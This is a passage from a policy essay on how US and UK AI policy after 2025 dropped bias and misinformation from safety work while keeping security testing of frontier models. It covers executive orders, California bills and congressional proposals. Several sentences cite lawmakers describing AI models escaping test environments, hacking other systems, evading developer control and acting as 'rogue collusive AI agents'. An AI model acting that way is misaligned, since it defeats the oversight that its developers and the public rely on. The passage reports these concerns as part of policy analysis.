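| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Targets laws that alter "truthful outputs" | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on AI and security | None | Voluntary access before release, based on cyber capabilities |

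### One revocation for the whole order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. He made no exception for its provisions on weapons or cyber attacks, so developers' duty to report on dangerous models ended along with the section on civil rights. A separate order on security might have survived, but that is far from certain. The administration complained in its July 2025 policy plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That complaint fits the reporting duty better than the civil rights section, which relied on existing law.

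Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and gave OMB 60 days to revise its memo on the government's own use of AI. He also wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump used "bias" to mean a political slant in the model, whereas Biden had used it mainly to mean unfair treatment of people. Trump's usage made the content of a model's answers a concern of federal policy from his first week in office.

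### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

The UK acted next, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to research criminal misuse of AI.

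Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled AI Security Institute, he said that the new name matched the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which included biased outputs and misinformation. It fits much better with the joint British and American evaluations of late 2024, which covered biology, cyber attacks and software. Ministers seem to have withdrawn a promise to work on bias and misinformation more than they cut existing work.

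Kyle assigned bias to other parts of his department. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. He gave neither one the institute's task of testing the newest models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

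The word "safety" had also lost support among people who did not allege censorship. Earlier that week, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President J.D. Vance had said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The computer scientist Andrew Ng welcomed the speech in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025). He argued that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it, and that the Bletchley summit had slowed European development by dwelling on science fiction. Ng would have dropped the label and the fear of catastrophe, but the harmful uses he wanted to stamp out included misinformation, one of the subjects that critics of censorship most disliked.

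The US change came in June 2025, in much stronger language. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick claimed that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He assigned the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop judged that the center's main role looked mostly unchanged.

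Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring anything, and its two published evaluations contain none. He added some tasks, such as looking for backdoors and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products. He did not name loss of control as a risk, so the testing that continued did not cover the full range of catastrophic risks. Kyle kept more of those risks in scope, and warned Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

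### Misinformation out, "truth-seeking" in

The Action Plan followed on 23 July. Under the heading of free speech, the administration told NIST to delete mentions of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its 2023 risk framework. It did not tell NIST to remove fairness from the framework's list of characteristics, and the instruction did not name the 2024 Generative AI Profile, where NIST had put its most detailed advice on false content.

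The next items in the plan brought the content of AI output back into federal policy. They recommended that the government contract only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and that CAISI test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. This explicitly gave the renamed institute the job of assessing political answers, which its predecessor's published tests had not done. Comparing a Chinese model's account of an event such as the Tiananmen Square massacre with the historical record is a reasonable way to detect censorship, but it still requires officials to decide which account is correct.

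Trump turned the purchasing recommendation into a rule the same day. In the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, science and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** The model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer does not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

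New contracts must include these principles. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Trump's first example of the problem was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers, which matches what critics found in Google's Gemini in 2024. He blamed the way the developer had trained the model and did not mention Biden's policies.

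Critics can object that this order is itself government pressure on speech. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* expected resistance from digital rights groups, which have long argued that the federal government should not police speech online. The order's wording gives them good reason to object. Trump singled out one set of ideas, and his definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A senior official called DEI the "main" target, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI Action Plan details race with China*. An official who enforces the neutrality principle might have to decide whether a model's explanation of racial inequality is scholarship or dogma. The industry newsletter article *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* welcomed the plan as a whole but called the order "wrong-headed".

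The administration replied in the order itself, where Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work "in the private marketplace" but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Like any customer, the government may choose what to buy, and a company that dislikes the terms can still sell its chatbot to everyone else. Trump also softened the terms. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) or other documents, and OMB had to leave room for different approaches.

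That reply is convincing for government copies but less so for the public product, because training a separate model for federal customers is expensive and a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everybody. Whether that would amount to coercion depends on what officials threatened and why, as in the *Vullo* case. But the contract terms are more binding than the July 2023 commitments on bias, which no agency could enforce through a contract. NIST's suggestion that developers filter false content was also voluntary, whereas a federal contractor can lose money over an answer that an agency considers untruthful.

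### Applying the speech argument to state laws

In December 2025 Trump extended the argument to the states with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It also directed the commerce secretary to list burdensome state laws, including any that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

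Trump's example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". Colorado aimed the law at consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, not at a chatbot's opinions. His argument has some force where a law counts unequal results as discrimination. If a bank's model predicts repayment accurately but approves fewer applicants from one group, changing the scores to equalise approvals makes them less accurate. Yet people have argued for decades about how to weigh accuracy against equal treatment in lending, and nobody normally calls the result censorship. Trump treated a rule on decisions as a rule on speech by describing the score as a "truthful output".

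The commerce secretary also had to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. That instruction could cover a state law that deals only with catastrophic risk if the law requires companies to publish reports, so leaving bias out of a safety law does not protect it from this kind of challenge.

The administration then asked Congress to limit federal officials. Besides the ban on partisan pressure on AI providers, its March 2026 national framework called for a way to seek redress when agencies censor expression on AI platforms. Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act, which she introduced on 11 June 2026, is one attempt to provide both. According to the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, a person could sue a federal employee who got an AI provider to do any of the following:

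- suppress or alter a model's outputs because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief
- change training data, model weights or settings in order to filter viewpoints
- deny or worsen someone's access because of their politics
- collect or disclose a user's prompts in order to monitor or punish lawful expression

Hageman's bill covers officials who "induce, or encourage" a provider as well as those who coerce one. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to persuade, so the bill would prohibit more than the First Amendment does. A tester who asks a developer to block instructions for a nerve agent should not be covered, because the request has nothing to do with viewpoint. A contracting officer who tells a vendor to remove "DEI" from a model's answers seems more likely to be, unless the bill makes an exception for purchasing. Hageman's office nevertheless cites the "woke AI" order in support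 of the bill.

### What remained of security testing

Throughout these changes, the administration kept supporting tests of frontier models for security risks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Action Plan called on CAISI to work with developers to evaluate national security risks. The plan also said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and proposed a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Most of this could have appeared in the security sections of Biden's order.

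The clearest case of separation is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified way to measure how good models are at cyber attack and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
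3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using this section to create a licensing requirement. Trump did not mention bias or misinformation in it. He also left out biological weapons and loss of control, so his definition of a covered model is much narrower than Biden's "dual-use foundation model".

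Even so, the White House expected the order to raise worries about speech. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, quote a social media post in which it denied overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The new scheme dealt only with cyber capabilities, yet the administration still treated government review of a model as a possible threat to speech. Daily, Halse and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had talked him out of a May draft with a 90-day voluntary review.

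Federal practice became stricter over the following months. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. They also reported that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### California's two narrow bills

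California is a better comparison, because its legislature considered two bills on catastrophic risk and left bias out of both. The first, SB 1047, applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyber attack on infrastructure. The state could have sued them if a model caused such harm.

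Andreessen's firm, a16z, campaigned against SB 1047 despite its narrow scope, as did Meta, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Opponents mainly argued that vague duties would burden start-ups, that companies would leave California, and that developers would stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Censorship was not the central argument, so the fight is evidence that much of the industry's resistance to AI safety rules had little to do with bias.

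Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in part that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would not have covered a small, cheap AI program that wrongly denied people medical care.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the law counts only death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident". The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Separate cases of discrimination could not add up to a catastrophic risk under this definition, however many people they affected.

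Legislators also amended SB 53 before it passed to reduce the burden on companies. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), prepared for a California Assembly committee, the amendments gave frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue lighter duties and required some types of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. Another amendment excluded risks from information that a model outputs if it is publicly available in substantially the same form. That exemption also helps protect speech, because the law gives developers no reason to suppress information, such as basic chemistry, that anyone can find in a library.

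California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both excluded bias, so bias cannot explain why SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 became law. The more plausible reason is that SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information and lacks SB 1047's broad liability for harm. A year had also passed between the two decisions, and models had improved.

### Whether the bills in Congress mention bias

Three major frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their comparison does not mention bias or misinformation.

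In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs justifies the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She mentions public safety, infrastructure and national security, but not discrimination.

The July version of Trahan's bill defined catastrophic risk much as California did. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists dangers including a model that evades its developer's control, or that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyber attack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. The bill text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes information already public in a similar form. The sponsors of all three proposals are clearly not trying to regulate bias,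 though Trahan has since revised her bill, and summaries of the proposals could omit a minor provision on bias.

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a partial exception. Introduced by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, it would make developers take part in a federal evaluation programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the harms it defines include loss of control, attacks on infrastructure, and "serious erosions of civil liberties". The last phrase could cover either biased policing or government censorship, which may make it easier for both parties to accept.

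### Framing and party support

The bills suggest that a narrow focus can attract some Republicans. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act. After the June 2026 order, Hawley called for mandatory testing, while the Democratic senator Mark Warner supported tests before release. None of this shows how voters respond to the wording.

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether describing AI risk as bias or as catastrophe changes support for regulation among Democrats and Republicans. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the same testing rule, justified as a guard against discrimination, biological weapons or both, and then compare support by party. An ordinary opinion poll cannot test this. Transformer's poll for its series on the 2028 election, for example, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but it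 did not compare framings. The belief that bundling bias with catastrophic risk drove Republican voters away from AI safety is plausible but untested.

### Why security testing survived

One possible explanation is that dropping bias made the tests acceptable to people who had objected to the institutes. This fits Lutnick's announcement, in which he condemned censorship and kept the security work. But no public record shows that he would otherwise have closed the institute, and other explanations have better evidence.

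Of these reasons, stronger models are the most convincing. In a February 2025 letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. In the US a year later, LawAI reports, Trahan joined the Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft frontier AI bill because of the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Daily and colleagues also write that the June 2026 order followed a period of heightened attention to what frontier models could do in cyber attacks.

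The security incidents of 2026 explain later events better than they explain the institutes' testing work or the June order. Both institutes had kept that work more than a year earlier, and Trump signed the order before the incident that led House members to propose an AI "kill switch" in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The incidents probably helped shift support from voluntary to compulsory tests, and brought loss of control back into the debate.

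Schiff also drew on the history that had made Andreessen suspicious of AI safety, writing that Congress had failed to regulate social media and foreign interference online and must not fail again with AI. A critic could quote that sentence as evidence of a plan to control speech, although Schiff was arguing for action against rogue agents.

A change of government explains some of what each country dropped, but not why both kept testing for security risks. Trump's victory explains the end of Biden's equity provisions and the new hostility to DEI. In Britain, however, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and a Labour minister put bias outside the institute's focus. Both new governments had inherited specialists with access to unreleased models, and both wanted to know whether those models could help an attacker. The institutes' published tests had already concentrated on that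 question, so ministers could remove bias from the mandate without giving up much existing work.
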